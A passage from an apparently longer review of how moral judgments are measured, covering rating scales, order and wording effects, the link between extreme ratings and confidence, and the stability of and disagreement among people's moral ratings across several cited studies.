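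Researchers can compare people's ratings of sounds with a meter reading, but no meter measures cruelty. They can still check whether a rater's ratios are consistent with each other. If a rater judges an assault to be three times as bad as a burglary, and the burglary twice as bad as a bicycle theft, they should judge the assault to be six times as bad as the bicycle theft. A rater who passes this test is using numbers coherently, but the numbers could still be wrong.

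The choice of method can change a study's conclusion, as Chituc and colleagues show with moral luck. Moral luck is the puzzle of two people who do the same thing with different results, such as two drunk drivers who run a red light, one of whom kills a pedestrian while the other hits nobody. Philosophers and psychologists often assume that people judge the unlucky driver more harshly. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery examined whether people still do so on reflection. When Chituc and colleagues replaced the Likert scales in a recent study of moral luck with magnitude estimation, the evidence pointed to essentially the opposite conclusion.

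A labelled scale could hide a real difference in how people judge the two drivers. People who read only about the driver who hit nobody may compare him with other drivers who got home safely, and people who read only about the fatal crash may compare it with other fatal crashes. One result of this kind makes conclusions drawn only from separate groups and labelled scales hard to rely on, though it doesn't settle the puzzle of moral luck.

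### The direction of comparison

Letting people see both acts gives them a shared range, but their ratings then depend on which act they judge first. In seven experiments with 6,075 American adults, Geiser, Silver and Small found in *Reluctance to Downplay* that people distinguish less between two wrongs when they judge the worse one first. People who start with the milder act readily condemn the worse one more, but those who start with the worse act often condemn the milder one just as strongly, even when it is plainly less bad.

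Geiser, Silver and Small (2022) presented an earlier version of the work as a poster, *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*. They asked 1,168 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how severely to punish sexual misconduct by the comedian Louis CK and by the film producer Harvey Weinstein.

| | Louis CK | Weinstein | Difference | Gave both the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis CK first | 4.9 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 6% |
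| Weinstein first | 5.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 17% |

People recommended a punishment 0.6 points higher for Louis CK, the milder case, when they had already judged Weinstein, while their recommendation for Weinstein hardly changed. Simple contrast would predict the opposite, because a milder offence should look less serious next to a graver one.

The researchers attribute the asymmetry to people's concern about how they will be seen. Saying that one offence is less bad than another can sound like making excuses for it, and people don't want to seem like someone who would do that. In line with this, the asymmetry was larger for judgments that reflect on someone's moral character and for offences that seemed especially important to condemn. Observers' judgments of other people's character followed a similar pattern, so raters may be right to expect disapproval.

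If this explanation is correct, a rating partly reflects what the rater is willing to say. Two people may privately see the same difference in severity between two acts but report different ones because one of them rated the worse act first.

Direct comparisons can also be unstable. For the poster, 593 people saw two cases side by side, such as a drunk driver who killed three people and another who killed one. When asked which case deserved less punishment, people were more likely to recommend equal punishment than when asked which deserved more. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the wording changed people's answers as well as their speed.

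The Weinstein figures also qualify the results of the prank experiments. Each group gave its first answer before rating the other man, and those answers were 4.9 and 7.6, so separate groups using an ordinary scale did distinguish the two cases. Perhaps this is because both cases bring to mind the same kind of misconduct. But the question was about punishment, and people may have a clearer idea of what a severe punishment is than of what "very immoral" means.

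### Four kinds of moral judgment

A scale can also shift because raters answer a different question from the one the researcher intended. Malle sorts the questions psychologists have used into four kinds of judgment. Some parts of the scheme are well supported, while others, especially the social uses, are more speculative.

| Kind of judgment | What people usually judge | What they consider | Social use |
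|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation ("bad") | anything, including accidents | the behaviour and its outcome | noticing violations |
| Norm judgment ("permissible", "forbidden") | an intentional action, usually in advance | the action | teaching and persuading |
| Wrongness judgment ("morally wrong") | an intentional action that someone has done | the action and the person's mental states | declaring that someone broke a norm |
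| Blame judgment ("deserves blame") | a person, for an intentional act or an accident | outcome, cause, intention, reasons and whether the person could have prevented it | criticising people and influencing what they do next |

Breaking your own leg is bad, but it isn't morally wrong. Hurting a child is normally wrong, but not when a father is pulling sea urchin spines out of his daughter's foot. A careless driver may deserve plenty of blame for a crash even though it wasn't an intentional wrong.

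In one study that Malle describes, participants judged the theft of $1,000 worth of clothes by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Who committed the theft affected how bad they found it, but not how morally wrong. A researcher who asked about "bad" and another who asked about "morally wrong" would have reached different conclusions about whether people go easy on their relatives.

Outcomes and intentions also carry different weight in different judgments. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, describe a continuum from judgments that depend entirely on what was in the wrongdoer's mind to judgments that barely depend on it. Malle reports that blame responds more to outcomes than wrongness and permissibility do, citing Fiery Cushman's 2008 experiments, among others. So if an act does more damage than anyone expected, its blame score may rise a good deal while its wrongness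 score barely changes.

People may also answer a different question when the one asked doesn't fit. Malle discusses a study in which older adults gave harsher wrongness ratings than younger ones. Half of the "actions" they rated were unintended outcomes, to which "wrong" doesn't easily apply. Malle suspects that participants rated blame instead, and that the age groups differed in how strongly they thought the person should have prevented the accident. If so, the scores would be a poor measure of how severe each group found the acts.

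### How much the wording matters

Direct tests of wording have given mixed results. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) asked 740 people to read 15 stories and rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the behaviour was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Each person saw only one of the four words. The averages were 5.81, 5.80, 5.59 and 5.45, so the largest difference was about a third of a point.

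Wording mattered more for some stories than for others. For stories about disgusting eating habits, putting "morally" in front of the adjective lowered the average from 4.09 to 3.37. The extra word may have reminded people that disgusting and immoral are different things. Wording never moved an average across the midpoint for these stories or for those about victimless taboos such as incest. The researchers concluded that wording changed only the "strength or certainty" of people's judgments in both groups of stories, and that studies with different wordings are broadly comparable.

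Someone who strongly agrees that an act was wrong might mean that it was very wrong, or might be very sure that it was at least somewhat wrong. An agreement scale can't distinguish severity from confidence, however well the statement is worded.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, object that small effects can still be meaningful. They had 660 people judge dilemmas in which someone commits a minor wrong to prevent a greater harm, and each participant answered every version of the question. Participants gave harsher ratings when asked whether the person "should" do it, or whether it was the "best action", than when asked about wrongness, blame, permissibility or acceptability. Malle's review wrongly cites this study as finding no differences between the terms, including "should".

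The study also varied what the story said about the law. On a seven-point scale, average condemnation was 3.35 when the story said the act was legal, 3.90 when it didn't mention the law and 4.37 when it said the act carried a prison sentence. The legal information affected ratings for every term, but its effect on "impermissible" was almost twice as large as on any other. Some people evidently take "impermissible" to mean partly "against the rules". The difference between terms did not hold up when the researchers analysed the data by dilemma instead of by participant, so it may not generalise to other stories.

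### Yes-or-no concepts on continuous scales

Malle suspects that rating scales hide the difference between "wrong" and "impermissible". They would if people answered both questions by judging something that comes in degrees, such as badness or blame.

Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, in *Within your rights*, blame the stories instead. Most studies use acts that are both wrong and impermissible, or neither. Murray and colleagues wrote stories about people who act selfishly but within their rights. In one, newlyweds on the way to their honeymoon ask a plane passenger to change seats so that they can sit together, and the passenger refuses. In another, a man mows his lawn early on a Sunday morning, knowing it will probably wake the neighbours.

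In their first experiment, 311 participants rated such behaviour on sliders from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged about 36 for goodness, on the bad side of the scale, but about 62 for permissibility, on the permissible side. Later experiments suggested why. Judgments about a person's rights predicted permissibility but not wrongness, while judgments about character did the reverse.

So people can separate the two concepts on continuous scales, at least when the stories give them a reason to. That weakens Malle's explanation for the earlier results. But a permissibility score of 62 could still reflect a degree of permissibility, some doubt, or a split between people who said yes and people who said no.

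The sliders had a midpoint labelled "neither permissible nor impermissible". In two later experiments, Murray and colleagues labelled the midpoint "unsure" or "not a clear case" and found similar patterns. They infer that participants treat the middle as a point of indifference whatever its label. The result would fit equally well if participants used "neither" to say that they were unsure. In that case, a score near the middle reflects confidence at least as much as permissibility.

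### Comparing ratings within a study, across studies and across raters

Severity ratings are most trustworthy when the same people rate all the acts in one session and the researcher only needs to know which of two clearly different acts is worse. Even then, the order in which people see the acts can affect their ratings. When O'Hara and colleagues presented three versions of the trolley dilemma, the average for all three was 3.73 if people began with diverting the train onto a sidetrack, but 4.90 if that version came last. This difference of 1.17 is more than three times the largest difference between the four adjectives. Presenting acts in random order stops this effect from favouring any one act, but each act's average then combines ratings from people who had seen different acts before it. Small gaps between acts therefore deserve little weight, and so do claims that one gap is twice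 as large as another.

A score of 3.5 in one study may be barely comparable to a 3.5 in another, even when the scales have identical labels, because the acts being rated alongside it differ. Zhang and colleagues used absolute scores to try to prevent this. Another option is to attach examples to the numbers. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, 151 students rated wrongness from 0 to 100 on a scale with six benchmarks from a national survey of crime severity. The benchmarks included a noise disturbance at 1, a stabbing that causes injury at 20, a fatal stabbing at 35 and a bomb that kills twenty people at 70.

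Benchmarks like these make it much harder for a prank to be rated above a war crime, but they also build in someone else's judgments. The bomb scores exactly twice as much as the fatal stabbing, so a student who thought it was twenty times as bad could not give it that rating.

Comparisons between raters are the least secure. Chituc and Scholl (2025), in *The El Greco Fallacy, this Time with Feeling*, explain why using the example of the painter El Greco, whose figures are elongated. One proposed explanation was astigmatism, but that would have stretched his view of the canvas as well as his view of the world, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Labelled scales can hide differences in the same way. Supertasters, who experience all tastes more intensely than others do, also have a more intense idea of what "very strong" means, so they may give the same ratings as everyone else.

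Chituc and Scholl tested this with ratings of anger. On ordinary scales, women reported more intense anger than men, as in earlier research. The difference disappeared on the general Labeled Magnitude Scale, which is designed for comparing groups. Taste researchers developed that scale because ordinary ones hid even the very large differences between supertasters and other people.

The argument about anger also applies to moral judgment, though the two are different. A group that finds every wrong twice as bad may also require an act to seem twice as bad before calling it "extremely wrong", and its ratings will then look like everyone else's. A statistical correction for lenient and strict raters can't recover a difference that the ratings don't show. If two groups' ratings do differ, the reason may be that the groups understand the labels differently.

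Magnitude estimation only partly solves this. If one rater finds the bicycle theft twice as bad as another does but agrees about everything else, that rater will give the prank 2 instead of 4 and the war crime 100 instead of 200. Researchers can still compare the ratios, since both raters judge the war crime fifty times as bad as the prank, but they can't compare the 100 with the 200 unless they know how bad each rater thinks the bicycle theft is.

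## Are people who give more extreme ratings also more confident?

People who choose answers near the ends of a moral scale usually report more confidence than people who choose answers near the middle. Extremity here means a rating's distance from the midpoint of a scale with opposite poles, so "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" are equally extreme.

A person can rate one act as more wrong than another without being more confident that it is wrong. Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril point out in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism* that many people are as sure that a selfish lie to a friend is wrong as they are that killing an innocent person is wrong, yet consider the killing worse.

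### How strong the link is

Heinzelmann and Tran report five studies in *Extremists are more confident*. In four of them, people rated claims about genetic technology on a six-point scale and said how confident they were in each rating. One claim was that genetic tests are impermissible even if a hereditary disease runs in the family. The researchers had not predicted the link between extreme ratings and confidence, but noticed it while trying out the questionnaire.

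| Study | People analysed | What they rated | Correlation with extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online pre-test | 79 online workers | 32 claims and short stories | confidence: 0.63 |
| Youth workshops | 33 teenagers | 35 ethical claims | confidence: 0.57 |
| Consumer conference | 16 adults | 6 claims about genome editing | confidence: 0.75 |
| Computer lab | 48 students | 18 claims | confidence: 0.59 before discussion, 0.55 after |
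| Brain scanner | 27 adults | 24 pictures of good and bad acts | response time: −0.28 |

These correlations compare rank orders, so a value of 1 would mean that a more extreme rating always came with more confidence. The pre-test used a different coefficient from the other studies, so its 0.63 isn't directly comparable with theirs. The scanner study used response speed instead of confidence ratings, because people tend to answer faster when they are sure.

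The lab study gives the best idea of the size of the effect. Each step away from the middle of the rating scale came with about 14 points more confidence, out of 100. The most extreme ratings were two steps further out than the mildest, so they came with almost 30 points more. This estimate accounts for some students being generally more confident than others. Extremity and the other factors in the model, such as age and gender, together explained only about 30% of the variation in confidence.

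Heinzelmann and Tran also note that their participants were confident about nearly everything. Average confidence was above the midpoint of the confidence scale even for the mildest ratings, so people who gave mild ratings in these studies typically felt fairly sure of them.

The pattern has clear exceptions. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) asked 3,288 people in one study and 582 in another to judge controversial acts, then discuss them in groups of three. The groups that reached agreement often included people with extreme views and low confidence, along with a "confident gray", the researchers' term for someone who is highly confident in a moderate view.

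Confidence can also be higher at only one end of a scale. In *Effects of Gender and Personality on First Impression*, people judged how trustworthy faces looked and rated their confidence in those judgments. Average confidence was 6.38 for trustworthy faces, 6.16 for neutral ones and 6.10 for untrustworthy ones, and the last two did not differ significantly. The researchers grouped the faces by appearance, not by each person's own rating, so the study doesn't directly test whether more extreme ratings come with more confidence. But it is a reason to check confidence separately for condemnation and praise on a moral scale.

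### Feeling of rightness and changes of mind

Confidence is useful partly because it may show which ratings people would keep after more thought. In *Metacognition in moral decisions*, Vega, Mata and colleagues (2021) ran two studies in which people gave quick, intuitive answers to moral dilemmas and reported their feeling of rightness, which is how right an answer feels when it first comes to mind. Participants then had extra time to think and could change their answers.

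Extreme first answers came faster and felt more right than moderate ones. It didn't consistently matter whether an answer was utilitarian (favouring the best overall result) or deontological (favouring a duty or prohibition). The feeling of rightness predicted how long people spent rethinking an answer and whether they changed it.

Two people can give the same rating but differ in how likely they are to stand by it. The rating alone doesn't show this difference, and its extremity is only a rough guide to whether someone will stand by it. Asking people how confident they are is also much easier than asking everyone to rate again a month later.

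### What discussion does to both

Confidence and extremity can rise together when people discuss a moral question. In Heinzelmann, Höltgen and Tran's *Moral Discourse Boosts Confidence in Moral Judgments* (2021), seventeen teenagers spent a weekend learning about and debating the ethics of genetic technology, while sixteen others attended a workshop on project management. Both groups answered the same questionnaire before and after their workshops.

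| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in ethical answers, ethics workshop | 71.1% | 80.1% |
| Confidence in ethical answers, project management workshop | 68.4% | 69.9% |
| Ethical answers at the very ends of the scale, ethics workshop | 19% | 26% |

These teenagers became more confident, although some philosophers think people should become less confident when they find that equally competent people disagree with them. Their confidence in wrong factual answers also rose, from 42.6% to 68.5%, so better knowledge can't fully explain the increase. However, the groups were small, and the teenagers chose their own workshop. The ethics workshop also combined expert talks, reading and debate, any of which could have caused the change.

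Heinzelmann and colleagues examined whether extremity raises confidence or the reverse. Extremity after the workshop predicted confidence at that point, but confidence beforehand did not predict people's views afterwards. They take this as initial evidence that extremity drives confidence.

That seems to be weak evidence about the direction of causation. The first result relates two answers given at the same time, so it largely restates the correlation. The second result is about where people ended up between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", not how far they were from the middle. If confidence pushed supporters towards one end and opponents towards the other, the two shifts could cancel out and make confidence appear to have no effect. Heinzelmann and colleagues also warn that participants may have expressed some of their confidence in the agreement rating, in which case the two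 measures weren't fully separate.

The lab study shows that people can become more confident without giving more extreme ratings. Students discussed half of the claims in anonymous online chats. Their confidence in those claims rose from 75.5 to 81.9, while their confidence in the other claims barely changed. The chat partners' ratings also moved closer together. When Heinzelmann and Tran compared equally extreme ratings, they found that discussion still added about four points of confidence.

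### Why extremity can't stand in for confidence

*Confidence in Moral Decision-Making* (Schooler, Okhan and colleagues, 2024) gives researchers good reason to ask about confidence directly rather than treat extreme ratings as confident ones. In the first study, 240 people made hypothetical choices between options that paid them more money and options that caused less physical pain, either to themselves or to someone else. In the second, 369 people made choices with real consequences, and the harm was a loss of money. After each choice, participants rated their confidence in it.

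The researchers used a computational model to estimate how much each participant valued each option. Participants were more confident when the two options differed more in value, in both moral and non-moral choices.

Two ratings can both be extreme and still be close together, so extreme ratings don't show that someone is confident about which of two acts is worse. Suppose someone rates betraying a friend at −9 and betraying a sibling at −8, on a scale from −10 to 10. The gap is small, so that person may be unsure which betrayal is worse. The same person may rate a small discourtesy at −2 and a small favour at 2, and choose between them easily even though both ratings are mild.

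People were generally more confident about profitable choices. But extra profit raised confidence less, and harm lowered it more, when the choice was of a kind that others typically find more blameworthy, such as hurting an innocent person more for one's own gain. So no single formula converts the strength of a preference into confidence, because the relationship depends on the kind of act.

These studies are about people's confidence in their own choices, and judging a stranger's behaviour may work differently. They don't contradict the correlation found in the rating studies, but they suggest the correlation could weaken or reverse when people are asked "which of these is worse?" instead of "how bad is this?"

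### Three explanations

One explanation is that confidence grows with distance from the line between acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose a rater has a rough impression of how bad an act is, and the true value is normally distributed around that impression with an SD of one point. The rater's chance of being on the correct side is then 50% if the impression falls exactly on the line and 98% if it is two points past it, by the same arithmetic that links severity to vote shares.

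This explains why people are surer that an extreme act is wrong, but not why they would be surer of the exact rating. In the same example, the true value has a 38% chance of being within half a point of the impression, however far the act is from the line. The end of the scale is an exception, because the last answer covers everything beyond it. Someone who strongly condemns an act may be almost certain that it is wrong but have little idea whether it deserves a 5 or a 6. The pre-test asked people how confident they were that their "decision is correct", which could mean confidence that the act is wrong or confidence in the exact rating.

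The threshold explanation also fits poorly with results from outside morality. Double, Pinkus and colleagues (2026), in *Rating our certainty*, asked people to date paintings on a scale from 1500 to 2000. People were most confident about dates near the ends, although the midpoint, 1750, doesn't mark any special divide between paintings. Confidence followed the same U-shape when people rated how much they liked paintings and how far they agreed with general statements about life.

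The pattern for dates would make more sense if doubt pulls answers towards the middle and people give extreme answers only when they are sure. Heinzelmann and Tran discuss a version of this idea from neuroscience. Someone who takes a moderate position may be confident in a moderate view or may have suspended judgment. The brain may even represent low confidence as a moderate opinion, in which case raters could confuse the two without meaning to.

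Even a perfectly careful rater could mix severity and confidence. Cohen and colleagues give the example of someone who is unsure whether eating meat is permissible. If it is, she gives it a moral value of 10, and if it isn't, −100. Some philosophers think that if she finds both equally likely, she should treat eating meat as having the average value, −45. If she reported that number as her moral score, she would give the same answer as someone who is certain the value is −45. The first person's score would change a lot if a good argument settled the question.

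The scale-use explanation also has a problem. If people use extreme ratings to express confidence, letting them state their confidence separately should make their ratings less extreme. Double and colleagues in effect tested this in three experiments with 200 people each. About half of the participants in each experiment had to state their confidence after every answer. The table shows the average squared distance of ratings from the midpoint of a scale from −10 to 10.

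| What people rated | Without a confidence question | With a confidence question |
|---|---|---|
| How much they liked paintings | 22.0 | 26.5 |
| Agreement with statements about life | 37.0 | 41.9 |
| When paintings were made | 25.4 | 22.2 |

Dates became less extreme, as the scale-use explanation predicts, but likes and opinions became more extreme. The differences were small, just under 0.3 standard deviations, and each barely reached statistical significance. None of the items involved judging a wrong act, though moral ratings probably resemble opinions more than dates.

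Double and colleagues suggest that when people state their confidence, they may stand by their first reaction and justify it to themselves, which makes their later answers more extreme. This fits the third explanation, in which extremity and confidence increase each other. Heinzelmann and Tran add a slower way that extremity could raise confidence. Someone with an extreme view can face stronger disagreement than a moderate can, so a person who has kept such a view may have had to defend it harder and may feel surer as a result. Heinzelmann and Tran acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that extreme views rest on stronger evidence.

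Feedback from the confidence question is probably too weak to produce the whole link. It can't explain why people answered faster at the extremes in the scanner study, where nobody asked them about confidence. But it could strengthen a link that already exists for other reasons.

A one-pole scale would help separate the first two explanations. On a scale from 1 (not wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong), the boundary between acceptable and wrong falls between 1 and 2. If confidence depends on distance from that boundary, it should be lowest near 2 and rise steadily towards 5. If unsure people choose ratings near the middle of whatever scale they see, confidence should be lowest at 3. All of Heinzelmann and Tran's studies used two-pole scales, where the boundary is also the midpoint, so their results can't separate these explanations.

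To test whether confidence and extreme ratings reinforce each other, researchers could raise people's confidence without telling them anything new about the acts, then have them rate the acts several times. If the threshold explanation is right, the ratings should not change. If people use the ends of the scale to express confidence, the ratings should shift toward the ends once, while choices about which of two acts is worse stay the same. If there is feedback, the ratings should keep getting more extreme for a while as confidence continues to rise.

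### What a middle answer can mean

People choose the middle of a moral scale for at least four reasons, and only some of them involve doubt.

| What the rater means | Invented example | Is the rater sure? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | someone takes the stairs instead of the lift | yes |
| Moderately wrong | someone reads a flatmate's private letter | yes |
| Cannot tell | someone takes cash from a drawer, and the story doesn't say whose it is | no |
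| Torn | someone breaks a promise to a friend in order to help a stranger | perhaps |

The label on the midpoint makes some of these readings more likely than others. A confidence question helps identify people who cannot tell, but it won't separate someone who sees nothing good or bad in an act from someone who sees plenty of both, because both could be completely sure of a midpoint rating.

"Cannot tell" also covers two kinds of doubt. The rater of the cash story lacks a fact, and one more sentence would probably settle the matter. Someone else may know every relevant fact about an assisted death and still not know what to think of it, and more detail in the story won't remove that doubt. Theisen studies this second kind, which he calls normative uncertainty, in a dissertation on the psychology of moral uncertainty.

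Raters who feel torn are the hardest to classify. According to Cohen and colleagues, the philosopher Makins has suggested that a person's moral confidence is a matter of how much their moral desires conflict. On that view, a torn rater is unsure by definition. But someone can be quite certain that an act is partly good and partly bad, and that the two roughly balance. The confident grays in the study by Navajas and colleagues show at least that people can firmly hold a view near the middle of the scale.

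### Odd and even scales

Some researchers use an even number of scale points to avoid these ambiguities, so there is no midpoint and everyone has to lean one way or the other. *Scale Effects in Moral Relevance Assessment* (2017) tests how this affects judgments about whether the difference between two options matters morally.

A scale with an odd number of points has a middle answer for people who think the difference is irrelevant. A scale with an even number has none, which suggests to participants that one option must be at least slightly better. The experiments showed that the choice between these scales can change the kind of judgment people express, not only its strength. They also ruled out several explanations based on simple measurement distortion. The paper concludes that people construct such judgments on the spot and that their answers need not reflect stable moral commitments,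 which fits with the instability of severity ratings.

Removing the midpoint therefore changes the question somewhat, rather than revealing which way undecided people "really" lean. It also doesn't get rid of doubt, because an unsure person can choose one of the two central answers. On Heinzelmann and Tran's six-point scales, participants were still least confident in their mildest ratings. In the workshop study, 42% of the ethical answers given before the workshop were a 3 or a 4. Some of those teenagers presumably had a mild opinion, and others had none.

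### Does moral confidence behave like a probability?

If moral confidence is a degree of belief, it should roughly follow the rules of probability. One rule, finite additivity, is that when two possibilities can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. So if a drink is certain to be either coffee or tea, and you are 70% sure it will be coffee, you should be 30% sure it will be tea. Desires don't follow this rule, because you can want both drinks very much.

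Cohen and colleagues used this difference to test whether moral judgments behave more like beliefs or more like desires. They gave people dilemmas with two opposed outcomes, such as a country admitting refugees or sending them back. Each person rated only one outcome, on a slider scored from 0 to 100. The researchers then added the average ratings for the two outcomes and measured how far the sum was from 100.

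A first study with 389 people confirmed that beliefs came closer to 100 than desires did. In the second, 355 people reported either how strongly they believed an outcome would happen, how much they wanted it, or how appropriate they found it.

| Question | Average distance from 100 |
|---|---|
| Belief | 7.0 |
| Moral judgment | 10.8 |
| Desire | 16.6 |

Moral judgments were significantly closer to 100 than desires were. They did not differ significantly from beliefs, but this doesn't establish that the two are alike, and a further analysis found no clear evidence for or against a difference. In a third study, with 717 people, desires about moral matters were also closer to 100 than other desires, as predicted if people want what they think is right.

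The results give some support to treating moral confidence as a degree of belief, as philosophers do when they weigh moral theories by how likely each is to be true. But participants rated to what extent they deemed an act appropriate, with no mention of confidence (the Hebrew word for "appropriate" has a stronger moral tone than the English one). Someone who answers 60 might be 60% sure that the act is right, or sure that it is only fairly appropriate.

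The sums slightly support the first reading. Degrees of appropriateness need not add up to 100, since both options in a dilemma can be quite acceptable, or both terrible. People may have turned a question about degree into a question about which option is right and how sure they were. If so, their ratings of appropriateness also reflected their confidence.

The sums would also come to 100 if nobody had any doubts. Suppose 60% of people find it entirely appropriate to admit the refugees and not at all appropriate to send them back, while the other 40% think the opposite. The averages are then 60 and 40. Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out answers at the ends and near the middle of the slider, but two groups that answer 90 and 10 would also produce sums of 100. Researchers would have to look at individual answers, and ideally ask each person about both options on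 separate occasions, to find out whether an average of 60 reflects partial confidence or a divided group.

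## When raters disagree, are they unsure?

People who disagree about a moral question may all be unsure of their answers, or they may be sure of opposite ones. Few studies have collected the confidence ratings needed to tell the two cases apart.

### How much people disagree about the same picture

The Socio-Moral Image Database gives an idea of how much people can disagree about morality. Crone and colleagues collected 820,525 judgments of 2,941 photographs from 2,716 people, about a third of them Australian students and the rest American online workers. Each person rated 30 to 40 photographs on eight scales. The moral scale ran from 1 (immoral or blameworthy) to 5 (moral or praiseworthy).

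The intraclass correlation, used here to measure agreement, is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the photographs. For single moral ratings it was between 0.40 and 0.60, which is "fair" by a common rule of thumb. So around half of the variation came from something other than the photographs, such as the rater's values, how they read the scale, or chance.

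The averages were much more reliable. If single ratings have a reliability of r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.45 and 25 raters, this comes to 0.95. That means another 25 people would produce similar averages, not that individual raters agree strongly with one another. A photograph that splits the population evenly between 1s and 5s will average about 3 in panel after panel.

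The standard deviations (SDs) of the moral ratings ranged from about 0 to about 1.5. Crone and colleagues found both agreement and wide disagreement across the moral range, although an SD of 1.5 is mathematically impossible for averages below about 1.7 or above about 4.3. They also collected extra ratings for the photographs with the least certain averages. Extra ratings make an average more precise, but they don't reduce the disagreement among raters.

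### Where the spread comes from

Crone and colleagues argue that this spread is more than random noise, and they suggest three sources for it.

A picture is ambiguous when people can read it in more than one way. One example is a photograph that could show either play-fighting or an assault. If one rater gives it a 1 and another gives it a 3, they may have the same moral views but see different events.

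Ambivalence means that one person sees both good and bad in the same picture. For example, a photograph might show a father hiding a loaf of bread under his coat while his hungry child waits by the shop door. A rater who responds to both the theft and the need might answer 2 or 4, depending on which seems more important at the time.

A picture is divisive when people agree on what it shows but judge it differently. A photograph of a hunter posing proudly with a dead lion would probably be divisive. Crone and colleagues had at least five liberals, five conservatives and five moderates or others rate every photograph on every scale, and made a preliminary attempt to identify pictures that divide people by politics or gender.

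They think further questions could separate the three sources. Their own data can't show ambivalence, because each person had to fit any mixed feelings about a photograph into one moral rating. A researcher could instead use a grid with separate axes for positive and negative reactions.

None of these sources is the same as doubt. A rater who notices both readings of the fight will probably feel unsure. But a rater who sees only an assault may be completely confident, and so may one who sees only play. An ambiguous picture can therefore split raters who are all confident.

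A fourth source, which Crone and colleagues don't list, is inconsistency. The same person may rate the same item differently on another day. The raters in their study judged each photograph only once on each scale, so measuring how common this is requires a different kind of study.

### When people disagree with themselves

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not do it), then answered again six to eight days later, after the researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise.

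About 49% of the ratings changed, by almost two points on average. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, so the person switched from saying that someone should act to saying that they shouldn't, or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one of their six answers. Reversals were rarest (8%) for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs, and most common (20%) for someone who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one.

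Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of the participants a third time to test whether they had changed their answers for good reasons, since such changes should last. But people who had changed an answer between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the stories or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

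Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong didn't ask about confidence, but they checked whether growing confidence could explain the changes in ratings. If it did, ratings that stayed on the same side of the midpoint should have become more extreme. Only 45% of the changes in those ratings were toward the extreme, so growing confidence is an unlikely explanation. Low confidence from the start would still fit the data.

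These dilemmas are meant to be hard, which might make people unusually inconsistent. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared them with general moral statements, such as the claim that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. In data from 127 people, between 10% and 20% of answers crossed the midpoint over periods of one to two and a half years. The items are too different for a close comparison, but if reversals came mostly from slow changes in people's values, we'd expect many more over two years than over a week. Much of the inconsistency probably already appears from one week to the next.

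### Do divisive questions also make individuals waver?

Two studies of choices between kidney patients suggest that raters who disagree are unsure. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed, for example, in the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and how many elderly people depended on them. In the larger of two experiments, the researchers analysed answers from 52 people, who saw the same six pairs up to 20 times over two weeks.

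For the three easy pairs, more than 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, and individuals gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. For the other three, answers split between 53:47 and 72:28, and individuals gave their usual answer only 86% to 88% of the time. They took 1.4 to 4.6 seconds longer on average when they departed from their usual answer, which is evidence against careless clicking.

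Boerstler and colleagues then used each person's other choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature. People were less consistent when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores.

Wavering doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, the average person would have given their more common answer about 59% of the time over 20 trials, far below 86%.

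The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement wavering explains. If a person gives their usual answer a share s of the time, two of their answers picked at random differ with probability 2s(1 − s). This averages about 20% across participants for the controversial pairs, though some participants were much steadier than others. Two answers from different people differ 40% to 50% of the time. So somewhat under half of the disagreement came from individuals wavering, and the rest came from differences between people that lasted at least two weeks.

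So some of the people on each side of the 53:47 split were there by chance, and might have answered differently a day later.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated this kind of study with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly balanced.

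The change may not all have been noise. Some participants seemed to simplify their approach over the sessions and consider fewer features, while others varied without any clear pattern. If a person settles on a simpler rule and sticks to it, their later answers arguably show their view better than the average of all their answers does.

Both research groups inferred how hard a choice was from people's other choices, so a changed answer is only indirect evidence of doubt. Someone can give opposite answers on different days and feel equally sure both times.

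### Direct tests of confidence against disagreement

The most direct tests compare how much raters disagreed about each item with how confident they said they were. Two recent tests, neither about morality, gave different results.

Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, expected raters to be less confident about the texts they disagreed on. Three annotators scored 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). After each score, they chose "not at all certain", "partially certain" or "entirely certain". The correlation between total confidence and total disagreement was −0.09. This was in the expected direction, but confidence accounted for less than 1% of the variation in disagreement.

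The reported p-value of 0.125 would fit about 290 texts rather than 1,000, so the analysis may have covered only part of the dataset. This matters little for the conclusion, because the correlation is tiny whether or not it is statistically significant. A bigger concern is that the confidence scale had only three steps, which may have been too few to show small differences in how sure the annotators felt.

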